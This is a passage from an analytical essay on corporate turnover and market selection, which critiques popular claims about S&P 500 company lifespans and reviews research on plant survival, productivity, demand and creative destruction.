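Solis, in *This is how the smartest companies are leading the tech (r)evolution*, interprets the 61 years as time that companies had already spent on the index by 1958. That is impossible because the index was too new. According to *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies* (Siegel and Schwartz, 2006), Standard & Poor's published its first stock indices in 1923 and a 90-company index in 1926, which it expanded to 500 companies in March 1957. Even if all 90 early members had stayed, the average company at the end of 1958 would have been on the index for only about seven years.

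The 61 years is almost certainly an expected tenure, which is what the magazine CFO calls it. Demographers calculate life expectancy from current death rates, and analysts can treat an index the same way:

$$\text{expected tenure} = \frac{1}{\text{yearly turnover}}$$

If 1.5% of the companies in an index are replaced each year, average tenure is 67 years. At 5% it is 20 years, and at 10% it is 10. IMD's *How to learn from the past without getting stuck in it* repeats another version of the claim, in which tenure falls from 67 years in 1920, although Standard & Poor's had no index that year.

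The 65-year average that Foster and Kaplan present as observed is also hard to believe. By 2001, a company on the 1926 list could have been there for at most 75 years. If the companies that left did so halfway through that period on average, about 73% of the original 90 would still have to be on the list for the average to reach 65. By comparison, only 94 of the 500 companies on the 1957 list (19%) were intact and still on it at the end of 2003.

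Expected tenure also fluctuates sharply when turnover is low. Standard & Poor's added 60 companies in 1976 and eight in 1977, so expected tenure calculated from a single year's additions would have risen from 8 years to 62. It again added only eight in 2003, which by the same calculation put expected tenure back above its 1958 level.

Innosight smooths out such jumps with seven-year averages. The table shows its figures converted back into yearly replacements. The values for 1965 and 1990 come from Innosight's 2016 report. The 2016 value comes from Wladawsky-Berger's (2020) description of Innosight's 2018 report, and the 2020 value comes from Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index*, which appears to chart the same series.

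| Year | Expected tenure | Replacements a year, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 61 years | 8 |
| 1965 | 33 | 15 |
| 1980 | 25 | 20 |
| 1990 | 20 | 25 |
| 2012 | 18 | 28 |
| 2016 | 24 | 21 |
| 2020 | 21 | 24 |

Well over half of the decline happened between 1958 and 1965, and that part amounts to seven more replacements a year. The 1958 figure is also the least reliable in the series. The 500-company index was less than two years old at the end of that year, so the figure must depend on very few years of data, on the old 90-company list, or on both.

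From 1990 onwards, expected tenure moves between 18 and 24 years with no steady trend. Apollo's chart omits the values for 2016 and 2020 and goes from 18 years in 2012 to 15 in 2026. The 2026 figure is a forecast, but the chart plots it beside the earlier figures as if it were a measurement.

The 1980 value has a different problem. Standard & Poor's redesigned the index in 1976 and added 40 financial firms at once. If the value averages the seven years up to 1980, it reflects about 140 replacements, and excluding those 40 would raise expected tenure from 25 years to 35. Huron, a consultancy that carries Innosight's 2021 report, gives 30 to 35 years for the late 1970s.

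Turnover has risen, but by much less than the popular claim suggests. Siegel and Schwartz counted 917 additions from 1957 to 2003, or about 20 a year, which gives an expected tenure of 25 years. Preston (2025), in *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant*, a post for the company that runs the index, counts nearly 800 changes between 1995 and June 2025, or about 26 a year, which gives an expected tenure of 19 years. The popular claim's "under twenty years" is therefore a fair description of the recent average, but its figure of sixty years for earlier tenure is not.

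### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Innosight's 2016 report forecast that tenure would shrink to 14 years by 2026 and that about half the index would change within ten years. A 14-year tenure means about 36 replacements a year. If every member is equally likely to leave, that rate removes 53% of the original companies in ten years. At 20 replacements a year, the ten-year total is 200, or 40% of the index, but only 34% of the original companies leave because some of the companies replaced joined during the decade.

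The assumption that all members are equally likely to drop off the list is fairly accurate. Given the average turnover over the next 47 years, it predicts that 77 of the 500 companies on the 1957 list would remain at the end of 2003. In fact, 94 remained, which suggests that established members were a little safer than newcomers.

Huron reports 20 replacements in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020, below the forecast pace. For half the index to change, the other seven years would need to average about 27 replacements, even if every company that left had been a member in 2016. Grayline Group's *Transformation is Rare* reports only slightly more, 28, for 2015. Innosight took the record mergers of that period as a sign that turnover would speed up, but mergers come in waves.

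More recent data support the same conclusion. According to Cryptopolitan's *S&P 500 sees declining company stability with average tenure under 20 years*, the Goldman Sachs analyst Ben Snider said in January 2026 that the index had replaced an average of 20% of its members every five years since 1985. At that rate, it would replace between 36% and 40% of them in ten years. A forty-year average cannot show what happened in one particular decade, but the forecast was very probably too high.

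Innosight forecast in 2012 that 75% of the S&P 500 would be replaced by 2027. If every company were equally likely to leave, that would require about 44 replacements a year for fifteen years. Innosight's 2018 report still predicted an average tenure of only 12 years by 2027.

### Why companies leave the index

According to Preston, about 70% of deletions since 1995 followed corporate events such as mergers. ETF Trends adds that the buyer is usually in the index too. When Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, for example, a place opened in the index even though Mobil's oil business remained in it as part of the merged company.

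*Corporate Longevity*, a study by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin and his colleagues, found that S&P 500 turnover was reasonably well correlated with an index of innovation but better correlated with merger activity (conclusion reprinted in The Acquirer's Multiple, 2020). The study describes turnover as rising slowly and coming in waves.

Mauboussin and his colleagues class about a third of removals as failures, meaning companies with poor returns to shareholders and below-average returns on their investments. At 26 removals a year, that is eight or nine companies, or 1.7% of the index. This rate is within the range of 0.8% to 5.1% that is consistent with exit records for listed companies in general. If rising turnover comes mostly from mergers, the failure rate may not have risen.

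The original 500 had similar fates. By the end of 2003, 125 were still intact, five of them in bankruptcy proceedings. Another 74 had gone private, and 30 had gone bankrupt or passed into state ownership. Most of the remaining 271 must have merged into other companies.

Even shrinking out of the index is not clear evidence of being unfit. Mauboussin and his colleagues found that investors would have made money by buying the removed stocks that still traded and betting against the stocks that were added. This is at most weak evidence for luck over Hanson's decaying cultures, because share prices already include what investors expect. A company's stock can be cheap enough to do well while its business keeps shrinking.

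Siegel and Schwartz make a related point against Foster and Kaplan's claim that the index would have done much worse without its new members. A buyer of the original 500 in 1957 who kept every share received in later mergers and spin-offs would have earned 11.40% a year to 2003, compared with 10.85% for the continually updated index. Over 47 years, that difference would have left the buyer about 26% richer.

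Yet the market value of the surviving original companies rose 6.4% a year, against 9.1% for the index. Siegel and Schwartz say that Foster and Kaplan confused market value with returns to investors. Part of the gap comes from dividends, which pay owners but leave the company smaller, much as in Dutta and Radner's model. A place on the index depends partly on size, so a company can fall in the rankings while earning good returns for its owners.

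Turnover also depends on the rules of the index. A committee chooses the members, and it considers sector balance and the amount of turnover as well as size and profit. Existing members do not automatically lose their places when they stop meeting the entry criteria. Preston gives this as one reason turnover did not jump in 2020, despite the pandemic. In June 2025 the committee passed over 27 eligible companies, including the online car dealer Carvana (Refinitiv, 2025). It admitted Carvana that December (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025).

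Newly listed companies must also wait twelve months before they can join the S&P 500. Veiga (2026), in *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*, reports that the index's committee considered cutting the wait to six months but decided against it, while the Nasdaq 100 introduced faster entry for very large companies. The same company can therefore replace an existing member many months earlier in one index than in the other.

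A change of rules also affected the Fortune 500, which ranks American companies by revenue. In *What Does Fortune 500 Turnover Mean?*, Stangler and Arbesman (2012) found that the median number of replacements was 29 a year from 1955 to 1993 and 39 from 1995 to 2011. Between those periods, *Fortune* began to admit banks, retailers, insurers and other service companies, so the two figures describe different populations. Stangler and Arbesman also found that turnover had been rising since 1980, before the change, but concluded that turnover was an unreliable economic indicator.

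Some of that turnover comes from companies that repeatedly leave the list and return. Stangler and Arbesman counted 248 companies that had come and gone twice, and one that had dropped off 14 times. Lasting replacement is slower. Mind Matters (2021) reports that 17 of the 100 largest companies of 1955 were still in the top 100 in 2020, which works out to an average loss of 2.7% a year, compared with yearly replacements of 6% to 8% on the longer list.

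### Leaders that have become harder to displace

A better test of competition is whether rivals overtake the leading firms in an industry. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) measured the chance that one of the four largest firms by sales in an American industry would no longer rank in the top four after four years. That chance has fallen since 2000.

Bessen and colleagues looked for a difference between the leaders and the next tier of firms that had changed at the same time as the decline. The gaps in mergers, research spending, lobbying and economies of scale had not changed. But the leaders' relative investment in intangible assets had grown enormously, above all in software they develop for their own use, such as the systems Walmart and Amazon use to manage stock and deliveries. The economists think this software accounts for most of the decline and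 that the relationship is probably causal. Timing alone would be weak evidence for that, since many things about large firms changed after 2000.

They were also surprised to find more displacement in industries with higher markups of price over cost. Leading firms with secure positions may therefore still face considerable price competition. Schumpeter would have agreed, but he expected competition from new products to unseat leading firms, and here new technology seems to have protected them.

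This decline is compatible with steady or rising index turnover because the two measures compare a company with different rivals. A steelmaker can remain first among steelmakers and still lose its place on the S&P 500 because software companies have outgrown the steel industry. By Innosight's count, the index had 16 information-technology companies in 1969 and 68 about half a century later, while industrial companies went from a third of the index to 68 companies. Some of the turnover that seems to show individual firms falling behind therefore reflects the decline of their industries.

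Newly listed companies have not been dying faster either. In *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) found that the share of them surviving five and seven years after listing fell from the 1970s to the 1990s and then recovered. They attribute the recovery mainly to a change in which companies list. The median company was 7.9 years old at listing between 1976 and 2000 and 9.5 years old after that, so more of the early failures now happen before listing.

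There are also fewer listed companies to challenge the largest. The number in the United States fell from a peak of more than 7,300 in 1996 to about 4,200 in 2022. A list of 500 could therefore include 7% of listed companies in 1996 and 12% in 2022, which by itself would make a place somewhat easier to keep.

### A century of rising concentration

The largest American corporations have meanwhile come to hold a much larger share of corporate assets. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax statistics, which group corporations by size. Between the early 1930s and 2018, the share of assets held by the top 1% of corporations rose from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

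Shares of sales and net income also rose. Concentration increased most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. The internet and the antitrust policy of the 1980s therefore cannot explain the first half-century of the trend.

These figures show what share of assets the largest firms hold but not which firms they are, because the tax tables contain no information on individual firms. The top 0.1% could hold 88% of assets every year even if half its members changed each decade. Kwon and colleagues also caution that concentration is not a measure of market power.

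Rising concentration could still reflect strong selection through growth, with better firms expanding at the expense of worse ones, as Friedman described, but chance can also produce it. Suppose an industry starts with 100 firms of equal size, and each year every firm grows or shrinks by 20% depending on its own coin toss. After thirty years the ten largest will typically have about 40% of the industry, up from 10%, although none of them was better than the rest. Distinguishing selection from chance requires data on whether the firms that grew were more productive or had some other advantage beforehand.

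## What decides which firms survive: productivity, price or demand

Many studies have found that firms with higher measured productivity are more likely to survive than others in the same industry, which is consistent with the selection Alchian and Friedman described. But most datasets record a firm's revenue and not how many units it sold, so researchers estimate output by dividing revenue by an average price for the industry. A firm that charges more than its rivals then looks more productive, even if it makes no better use of its workers and machines.

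Suppose two concrete plants have the same staff, trucks and materials. One makes 1,000 cubic yards and sells them at $100 each. The other makes 900 and sells them at $120, perhaps because its nearest rival is an hour's drive away. The second plant makes 10% less concrete but takes in 8% more revenue. If the first plant closes, the market has removed the more productive one, but a researcher with only revenue data will conclude that it removed the less productive one.

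Economists call units of output per unit of input physical productivity, and value of output per unit of input revenue productivity. In logarithms, the two differ by the plant's price:

$$\text{revenue productivity} = \text{physical productivity} + \text{price}$$

Higher productivity and higher prices both raise profit, so either could keep a firm alive. To separate their effects, researchers need records of quantities as well as sales. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, used such records for American plants that make any of eleven simple products.

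### How an inefficient plant can survive

Foster and colleagues begin with a model in which a plant's survival depends on a single number:

$$\varphi = \delta - \frac{w}{\omega}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much above the usual price customers will pay for this plant's product, $w$ is the price of its inputs, and $\omega$ is its physical productivity, so $w/\omega$ is its cost per unit. The plant stays open if $\varphi$ is above a cut-off shared by the whole industry. A concrete plant with costs of $95 a yard, whose customers will pay $10 extra, is therefore as safe as one with costs of $85 whose customers will pay nothing extra.

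The model also predicts that efficient plants will charge less. A plant that cuts its costs by $10 a yard maximizes its profit by lowering its price by $5, because the profit on the extra sales exceeds the revenue it loses by charging less. Because its price falls, its revenue productivity rises by less than its physical productivity.

The cut-off is higher where customers can easily switch between producers, and where new firms can enter cheaply. Selection should therefore be harsher for a product like gasoline than for one that customers choose by taste or distance. Backus (2014) points out that this makes markets hard to compare. The surviving plants in a competitive market will be more productive on average because the weak ones have closed, even if competition hasn't made any plant better.

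### Eleven products that are easy to count

The products were cardboard boxes, white bread, carbon black (a powder used in tyres), roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, gasoline, block ice, processed ice, hardwood plywood and raw cane sugar. Foster and colleagues chose them because one plant's output is much like another's. Unlike a thousand cars, a thousand cubic yards of concrete is about the same thing wherever it comes from.

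They used 17,669 plant observations from 1977 to 1997 from the U.S. Census Bureau's Census of Manufactures, which covers every American factory once every five years. They left out the smallest plants, typically those with fewer than five employees, because the bureau doesn't collect detailed production data from them.

Concrete accounts for 69% of the observations, so results that count every plant equally are mostly about concrete. Gasoline accounts for 79% of the revenue, so results that weight plants by revenue are mostly about oil refineries. The main findings on survival are similar either way, which makes it less likely that they reflect a peculiarity of one industry.

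Even among makers of such uniform goods, a plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity made about 30% more than the average plant from the same inputs. As the model predicts, efficient plants tended to charge less, with a correlation of −0.54 between physical productivity and price. Plants with high revenue productivity, the usual measure, tended to charge slightly more. That measure therefore understates the productivity of efficient plants that charge low prices.

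### Separating demand from price

A plant's price alone does not reveal how much customers want its product, since a high price may reflect either loyal customers or high costs. Foster and colleagues therefore measured demand as how much a plant sold compared with what one would expect at its price. For that they first had to know how sales respond to price, and they estimated this separately for each product:

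$$\ln q = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \ln p + \alpha_2 \ln(\text{local income}) + \text{year effects} + \eta$$

Here $q$ is the quantity sold, $p$ is the price, and $\eta$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

A simple regression of sales on price would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are, because plants with strong demand both charge more and sell more. To correct for this, Foster and colleagues used physical productivity as an instrument, meaning something that changes the price without affecting how much customers want the product. A builder doesn't care how many hours of labour went into a yard of concrete, but a plant that needs fewer hours can charge less. If sales rise as efficiency lowers the price, the increase must be the customers' response to price.

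In the simple regression, a concrete plant that charges 1% more sells 0.8% less. Correcting the estimate with the instrument raises that drop to 5.9%.

Suppose a concrete plant charges 2% more than average. At that price it should sell about 11% less than the average plant. If it actually sells 50% more, its demand is about 69% above average, because 1.50 divided by 0.89 is 1.69. (Foster and colleagues also count the effect of local income as part of demand.)

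The method assumes that price is the only reason efficient plants would be more popular than others. If they also attract customers for other reasons, perhaps because a well-run plant delivers on time, the estimates overstate how much low prices attract customers and understate the correlation between efficiency and demand.

### Which plants closed

Over the five years between censuses, 19.6% of the plants closed or stopped making the product, which is about 4.3% a year. The five-year rate ranged from 9% for gasoline to 28% for processed ice. The table shows how the chance of exit changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait.

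| Trait | What one standard deviation means | Change in the five-year chance of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity | 25% more revenue from the same inputs | −1.4 points |
| Physical productivity | 30% more output from the same inputs | −1.0 |
| Physical productivity, comparing plants with the same price | as above | −1.6 |
| Price | a 20% higher price | −0.4 |
| Price, comparing equally efficient plants | as above | −1.2 |
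| Demand | 3.2 times the sales at the same price | −5.0 |

Price on its own has an effect on survival too small to distinguish from zero, because a high price can reflect either strong demand, which helps a plant survive, or high costs, which hurt its chances. Among equally efficient plants, a high price mainly reflects strong demand, and the effect triples. Efficiency also matters more among plants that charge the same price, because the more efficient ones keep all of their cost savings instead of passing some on to customers.

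Foster and colleagues concluded that demand was the dominant influence on survival. In the version of the study published in the *American Economic Review*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) again concluded that research using revenue productivity had understated the effects of both efficiency and demand. They say that work on Colombian plants, which also used separate data on prices, produced findings consistent with their own.

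The comparison between efficiency and demand depends heavily on the unit of comparison. In the estimates that include both traits, 10% more efficiency lowers the chance of exit by about 0.3 percentage points and 10% more demand lowers it by about 0.45, a difference within the margin of error. Demand has a much larger effect per standard deviation, mainly because plants differ far more in demand than in efficiency. A given percentage shortfall in either may therefore raise the risk of closure about equally, while demand still accounts for more of the closures.

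Demand in this sense is closely related to size, since a plant that sells a lot at an ordinary price is a big plant. Big plants may survive for other reasons, such as easier credit or equipment that would be costly to abandon. Foster and colleagues deliberately did not control for size, which they regard as a result of efficiency and demand. That is reasonable, but the five-point effect could then include advantages of size unrelated to what customers want.

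Plants that closed were on average only 2% less efficient than those that stayed open. If efficiency follows a bell curve, a plant that closed would have been more efficient than a randomly chosen survivor about 48% of the time. The same calculation for demand gives about 41%. Neither trait would help much in predicting which of two plants will close, though both clearly matter across thousands of plants.

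### New plants and growth in efficiency

When Foster and colleagues weighted plants by revenue, new plants produced about 10% more than incumbents from the same inputs and charged about 5% less. When they counted every plant equally, new plants were only 1.7% more efficient and their prices were not reliably lower, so the evidence for lower prices comes mainly from large plants.

Earlier researchers measured productivity by revenue and found little difference between new and established plants. They inferred that newcomers lose whatever they gain from modern equipment while they learn to run it. Foster and colleagues think part of the explanation is that newcomers charge less, so revenue productivity understates their efficiency. They do not explain the lower prices, although a plant without regular customers has an obvious reason to charge less to attract them.

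This affects how much credit entry gets for growth. Let $p_i$ be a plant's productivity in logarithms, $s_i$ its share of sales, and $P$ the industry's average productivity, with a prime marking values five years later. Foster and colleagues divide the industry's growth into five parts:

$$\Delta P = \sum_{\text{stay}} s_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_{\text{stay}} \Delta s_i\,(p_i - P) + \sum_{\text{stay}} \Delta s_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_{\text{enter}} s_i'\,(p_i' - P) - \sum_{\text{exit}} s_i\,(p_i - P)$$

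| Source of growth over five years, in percentage points | Physical productivity | Revenue productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving plants improve | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| Plants that were efficient at the start gain share | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Plants that improve also gain share | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| Efficient plants enter | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Inefficient plants exit | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Total | 5.09 | 5.09 |

Entry and exit together contribute 1.34 points with the physical measure and 0.90 with the revenue measure. A second way of dividing up the growth gives almost the same figures for entry and exit, and 3.8 to 4.0 points for improvement by surviving plants. These averages are weighted by revenue, so they mainly describe refineries and may represent the whole economy poorly.

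Exit adds only 0.12 points, or 0.31 by the second method. Closing the worst plants did far less for efficiency than opening good ones did, which gives little support to the view that competition works by removing the unfit. The second row is slightly negative because plants that started out more efficient tended to lose share, contrary to Friedman's expectation that efficient firms would win by growing. Plants gained share if they became more efficient.

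### What demand may stand for

Demand here is whatever remains after accounting for price and efficiency, so it could include several things. Foster and colleagues suggest local differences in how much customers buy, remaining differences in quality, and market power. Reputation and long-standing customer ties would affect the measure in the same way.

Location is a plausible source of differences in demand among plants that make concrete, ice, bread and boxes, since most shipments of these products, by weight, travel less than 100 miles. A concrete plant on the edge of a growing city will sell far more at a given price than an identical plant in a town that is losing people. If the second plant closes, the cause is its location, so the closure is closer to drift than to selection and does nothing to spread a better way of making concrete.

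Reputation is closer to a trait of the firm, and differences in sales by plant age are some evidence that it takes time to build. With every plant weighted equally, new plants sold 43% less at a given price than plants at least fifteen years old. The gap was 33% for plants that had entered one census earlier and 27% for those that had entered two censuses earlier. Some of this narrowing must come from plants with few customers closing, which raises the average without any plant becoming better known.

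Market power would be a less welcome explanation. If one company owns every ice plant within reach of a city, each plant can charge more and still sell plenty. Each will appear to have strong demand and will probably survive, though its customers just have nowhere else to buy ice. Quality differences would mean that the market was rewarding something useful, but Foster and colleagues think they are small for such products. Still, quality differences could also produce the negative correlation between efficiency and price, because better goods usually take more inputs and sell for more.

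### Whether productive firms grow faster

For large firms, which rarely close, selection has to work mostly through growth. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues asked how much of the difference in firms' sales growth comes from differences in productivity in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015). They studied 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. All the American firms were publicly listed. They measured productivity as value added per worker (revenue minus the cost of non-labour inputs, divided by the number of employees), so the measure includes the effect of price.

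In the typical industry, productivity accounted for 19% of the variation in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain. Lasting differences between firms that were unrelated to productivity accounted for more. Dosi and colleagues had expected market forces to be stronger in Britain and the United States, but found no sign that they were.

Almost all of the effect came from changes in productivity. The typical estimate was about +0.2 for a firm's productivity this year and −0.2 for its productivity last year. A firm 30% more productive than its rivals in both years would gain nothing, because the two effects cancel out. A firm that went from average to 10% above average would grow about two percentage points faster that year. In the gasoline and concrete data, plants similarly gained share by improving rather than by already being efficient.

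Even this may overstate how much markets reward efficiency. If a manufacturer wins a large order and fills it without hiring, its sales and its value added per worker rise together, although its methods may not have improved. Dosi and colleagues generally found that past growth did not predict later productivity, but that test wouldn't detect a link within the same year. They accept that the likely biases would exaggerate the role of productivity, and when they compared averages over several years, productivity explained only 10% to 15% of the differences in growth.

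They attribute the weak effect to industries containing several separate markets. A Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari are all cars, but their makers hardly compete, so Ferrari's value added per worker doesn't affect Fiat's sales. Within each market, a firm that improves may still take customers from its direct rivals. This is plausible for cars but can't be the whole explanation, because gasoline isn't divided into such distinct markets and efficient refineries didn't gain market share either.

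Another possibility is that productive firms keep their advantage as profit. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010), by Secchi and four co-authors, found that in large samples of French and Italian firms, the more efficient ones were persistently more profitable, but neither efficiency nor profitability had much connection with growth. Friedman's argument depends on profitable firms using their profits to expand. If they pay the money to their owners instead, or have no good use for a second factory, the owners benefit but the firms' methods don't spread.

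Smaller firms may face stronger selection. In Britain and the United States, productivity explained more of the growth of manufacturers with fewer than 250 employees than it did for larger ones. The pattern was unclear in France and mixed in Germany.

### A weaker response to productivity since 2000

The link between productivity and growth has also weakened in the United States. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations for why American workers and jobs were moving between businesses less than they used to. Businesses might have become more alike, leaving less reason for jobs to move between them, or they might have started responding less to changes in their own productivity.

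Decker and colleagues found that businesses' fortunes had become more varied, but employment had become less responsive to productivity. A business whose productivity rose relative to others added fewer workers than a similar business would have earlier. In the working-paper version (Decker and colleagues, 2018), they estimated that the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 was half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two-thirds of its peak across the economy.

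A change of that size would matter a good deal over time. A productive young firm that added jobs 4% a year faster than its rivals would double in size relative to them in about 18 years, but if that advantage fell to 2%, doubling would take about 35 years.

Decker and colleagues think it has become more costly or difficult for businesses to adjust their workforces. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the years after 2000 include the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, while the earlier period had no comparable crisis. When credit is scarce, even a firm that has just become more productive may be unable to expand. The objection would be much weaker if firms' response to changes in productivity had already declined before 2008.

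Prices may also be part of the explanation. If a firm's measured productivity rises because it has started charging more, it has no reason to hire and may need fewer workers because it sells less. If some firms gained more power to raise prices, hiring would therefore appear to respond less to productivity, even if firms responded to real gains in efficiency as they always had.

### How fast selection on efficiency would change an industry

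The table below replaces the invented death rates of types A and B with rates estimated from the eleven products. At the start, half of an industry's plants are one standard deviation above average on a trait and the other half are one standard deviation below. Entrants copy the survivors, and no plant changes type.

| Trait | Five-year chance of exit, better and worse plants | Better plants' share after 10 years | After 30 years |
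|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 14.6% and 24.6% | 56% | 68% |
| Physical productivity, at the same price | 18.0% and 21.2% | 52% | 56% |
| Physical productivity | 18.6% and 20.6% | 51% | 54% |

In the last two rows, the better plants make almost 70% more than the worse ones from the same inputs, but thirty years of closures would raise their share only from 50% to about 55%. In the invented industry, yearly exit rates of 8% and 12% raised type A's share to 79% in the same time.

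Selection on efficiency is probably even slower in reality, because a plant's efficiency changes over time. After five years, a surviving plant that had been 30% more efficient than average was typically only about 8% more efficient. Differences in demand lasted longer: a plant that had sold 3.2 times as much as the average at a given price still sold about twice as much. Selection therefore has more time to act on differences in demand. An owner deciding whether to close also has less reason to worry about low efficiency, which may soon improve, than about low demand.

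Measurement error may explain some of that fading. If a plant overstates its tonnage in one census, it will look efficient that year and ordinary five years later. Such errors would also make efficiency seem less important for survival than it is, but they would have to be very large to turn 54% into anything like 79%.

These estimates suggest that competition does not quickly remove inefficient producers, at least in these trades. A producer with enough customers can apparently stay inefficient for years, while one that improves seems to gain sales fairly soon. If so, competition would raise efficiency mainly by giving existing firms a reason to change.

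## How much growth comes from replacing firms and how much from firms improving

If firms make most of their progress while they stay in business, firm deaths account for less economic change than turnover counts suggest. Among plants making gasoline, concrete and other simple goods, about two-thirds of productivity growth came from improvement at surviving plants. But that calculation covers only eleven products, and it does not show whether a company became more productive by refining its own product or by taking over a rival's.

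### The theory that growth comes from replacement

The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned Schumpeter's idea into mathematics in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). One firm owns the best version of a product and earns a monopoly profit from it. Outsiders pay for research, and the first to find a better version takes over the market, until someone else displaces the new owner in turn. In a simple form of the model, the value of owning the best version, $V$, and the economy's growth rate, $g$, are

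$$V = \frac{\pi}{r+\tau}, \qquad g = \tau \ln \gamma$$

Here $\pi$ is the yearly profit, $r$ the interest rate, $\tau$ the yearly rate at which better versions arrive, and $\gamma$ the factor by which each one improves the product. Suppose the profit is £10 million, the interest rate is 5%, and each new version is 10% better. If $\tau$ is 10% a year, the position is worth £67 million and the economy grows by 0.95% a year. Doubling $\tau$ doubles growth but cuts the value of the position to £40 million. Faster displacement therefore makes research less rewarding, which limits how much firms do.

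In the basic model, the firm that owns a product does no research. If the product earns £10 million a year and the next version would earn £11 million, an outsider who invents that version gains £11 million a year, while the owner would gain only £1 million. Every improvement therefore brings a change of owner. This result depends on the model's assumptions, since real firms do improve their own products.

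The theory of creative destruction explains how a national economy can grow smoothly while its firms rise and fall, because upheavals in thousands of separate markets happen at different times. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 economics Nobel "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). Economists have had to estimate indirectly how much growth actually takes this form.

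### Inferring innovation from jobs

Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, divided American productivity growth among three sources. The first is creative destruction, which they define as a firm improving on another firm's product and taking it over. The second is new varieties, which do not replace an existing product, and the third is firms' improvements to their own products. In shops and services, a "product" may be an outlet, so a new Walmart store would count as one.

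They used census records of private employers outside farming from 1983 to 2013, leaving out mining and education. The records contain the number of workers at each firm but nothing about what it sells. To get from one to the other, Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that a firm's employment depends on the quality, $q$, of each product it owns:

$$\text{employment} \propto \sum_j q_j^{\,3}$$

If a firm makes one of its products 7.5% better, it will employ about 24% more people to make that product than it otherwise would. If a rival takes over the product, all of the product's jobs move to the rival. Creative destruction should therefore produce many very large gains and losses of jobs, while improvements to a firm's own products should produce small ones.

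They first simulated economies with a single source of growth. In the simplest version with only creative destruction, most growing firms double their number of products and most shrinking firms lose half. Large firms almost never exit, because they would have to lose every product at once. When growth comes only from firms improving their own products, no firm enters or exits, and none loses more than a quarter of its jobs in five years. Firms shrink only because others have improved and wages have risen.

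The real economy was somewhere in between. Many firms closed or shrank drastically, which own improvements cannot explain. But about a third of all new jobs came from firms that grew less than threefold over five years, more than creative destruction alone would produce. Exit rates also fell only slightly with size, from about 8% a year for firms with below-average employment to 6% for the rest. (The average firm had only about 23 workers, and firms that were bought could count as exits.)

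Garcia-Macia and colleagues then looked for the mix of innovations that best reproduced ten such statistics. In the best fit for 1983 to 1993, every product improves once in five years. The firm that already makes the product is responsible for 69% of these improvements, new firms for 22% and other established firms for 9%.

| Share of productivity growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
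| Creative destruction by new firms | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Creative destruction by established firms | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| New varieties | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Firms' improvements of their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Total growth, per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |

New firms here are less than five years old. Firms' own improvements added about one percentage point a year to growth in both the first decade and the last. Their share of growth rose because the other two sources each shrank by about 0.16 points.

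The measured fall in new varieties mostly reflects slower employment growth. Because the average firm stayed about the same size, Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred growth in the number of products from employment growth, which slowed from 2.4% a year to 0.5%. By this method, a country with a constant workforce would appear to have hardly any net growth in varieties, however much its firms innovated.

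The movement of jobs between American firms has declined, but Hsieh and Klenow have called it a myth that this must mean less innovation, according to Gopinath (2017). Their estimates partly support this view. Jobs created over five years fell from 44% of employment in the first decade to 32.5% in the last, while growth from firms' own improvements held steady. But growth from creative destruction fell by about a third.

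### How far the job figures can be trusted

The method works only if employment follows product quality. *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, attributes about 25% of growth to creative destruction. Other reasonable ways of measuring the same changes give estimates from about 11% to 49%.

| How job changes are measured | Creative destruction's share of growth, 2003–13 |
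|---|---|
| Over one year | 10.9% |
| Over five years, without mergers | 19.7% |
| Over five years, inferred from firms' output | 21.3% |
| Over five years (main estimate) | 22.7% |
| Over five years, inferred from firms' productivity | 49.2% |

The share of growth attributed to replacement is lower when measured over one year, because a displacement that takes several years looks like a series of small changes. The same problem probably affects the main estimate, which uses five-year periods. A supermarket chain that grows by 12% a year will more than triple in size in a decade, perhaps ruining several rivals, but it grows by only 76% in any five years, so its growth would count as evidence of firms improving. Garcia-Macia and colleagues chose five years partly because new firms need time to reach their proper size, but some need longer.

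The 49% figure comes from calculating how many workers each manufacturer would have had if employment had followed measured productivity exactly. Jobs would then have moved around far more than they did. Hiring costs and scarce credit may hide much of the displacement that innovation causes, or the difference may come from measurement error, because a 10% error in a firm's productivity becomes a 33% error in its calculated employment. Such errors look just like creative destruction, so 49% is probably too high.

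Some of the job losses had nothing to do with innovation. Few of the American builders that closed during the housing crash of the late 2000s, for example, had lost their customers to a firm that built better houses. Garcia-Macia and colleagues compared firms within detailed industries to reduce this problem, but they still had to attribute the remaining job changes to innovation, which could overstate creative destruction.

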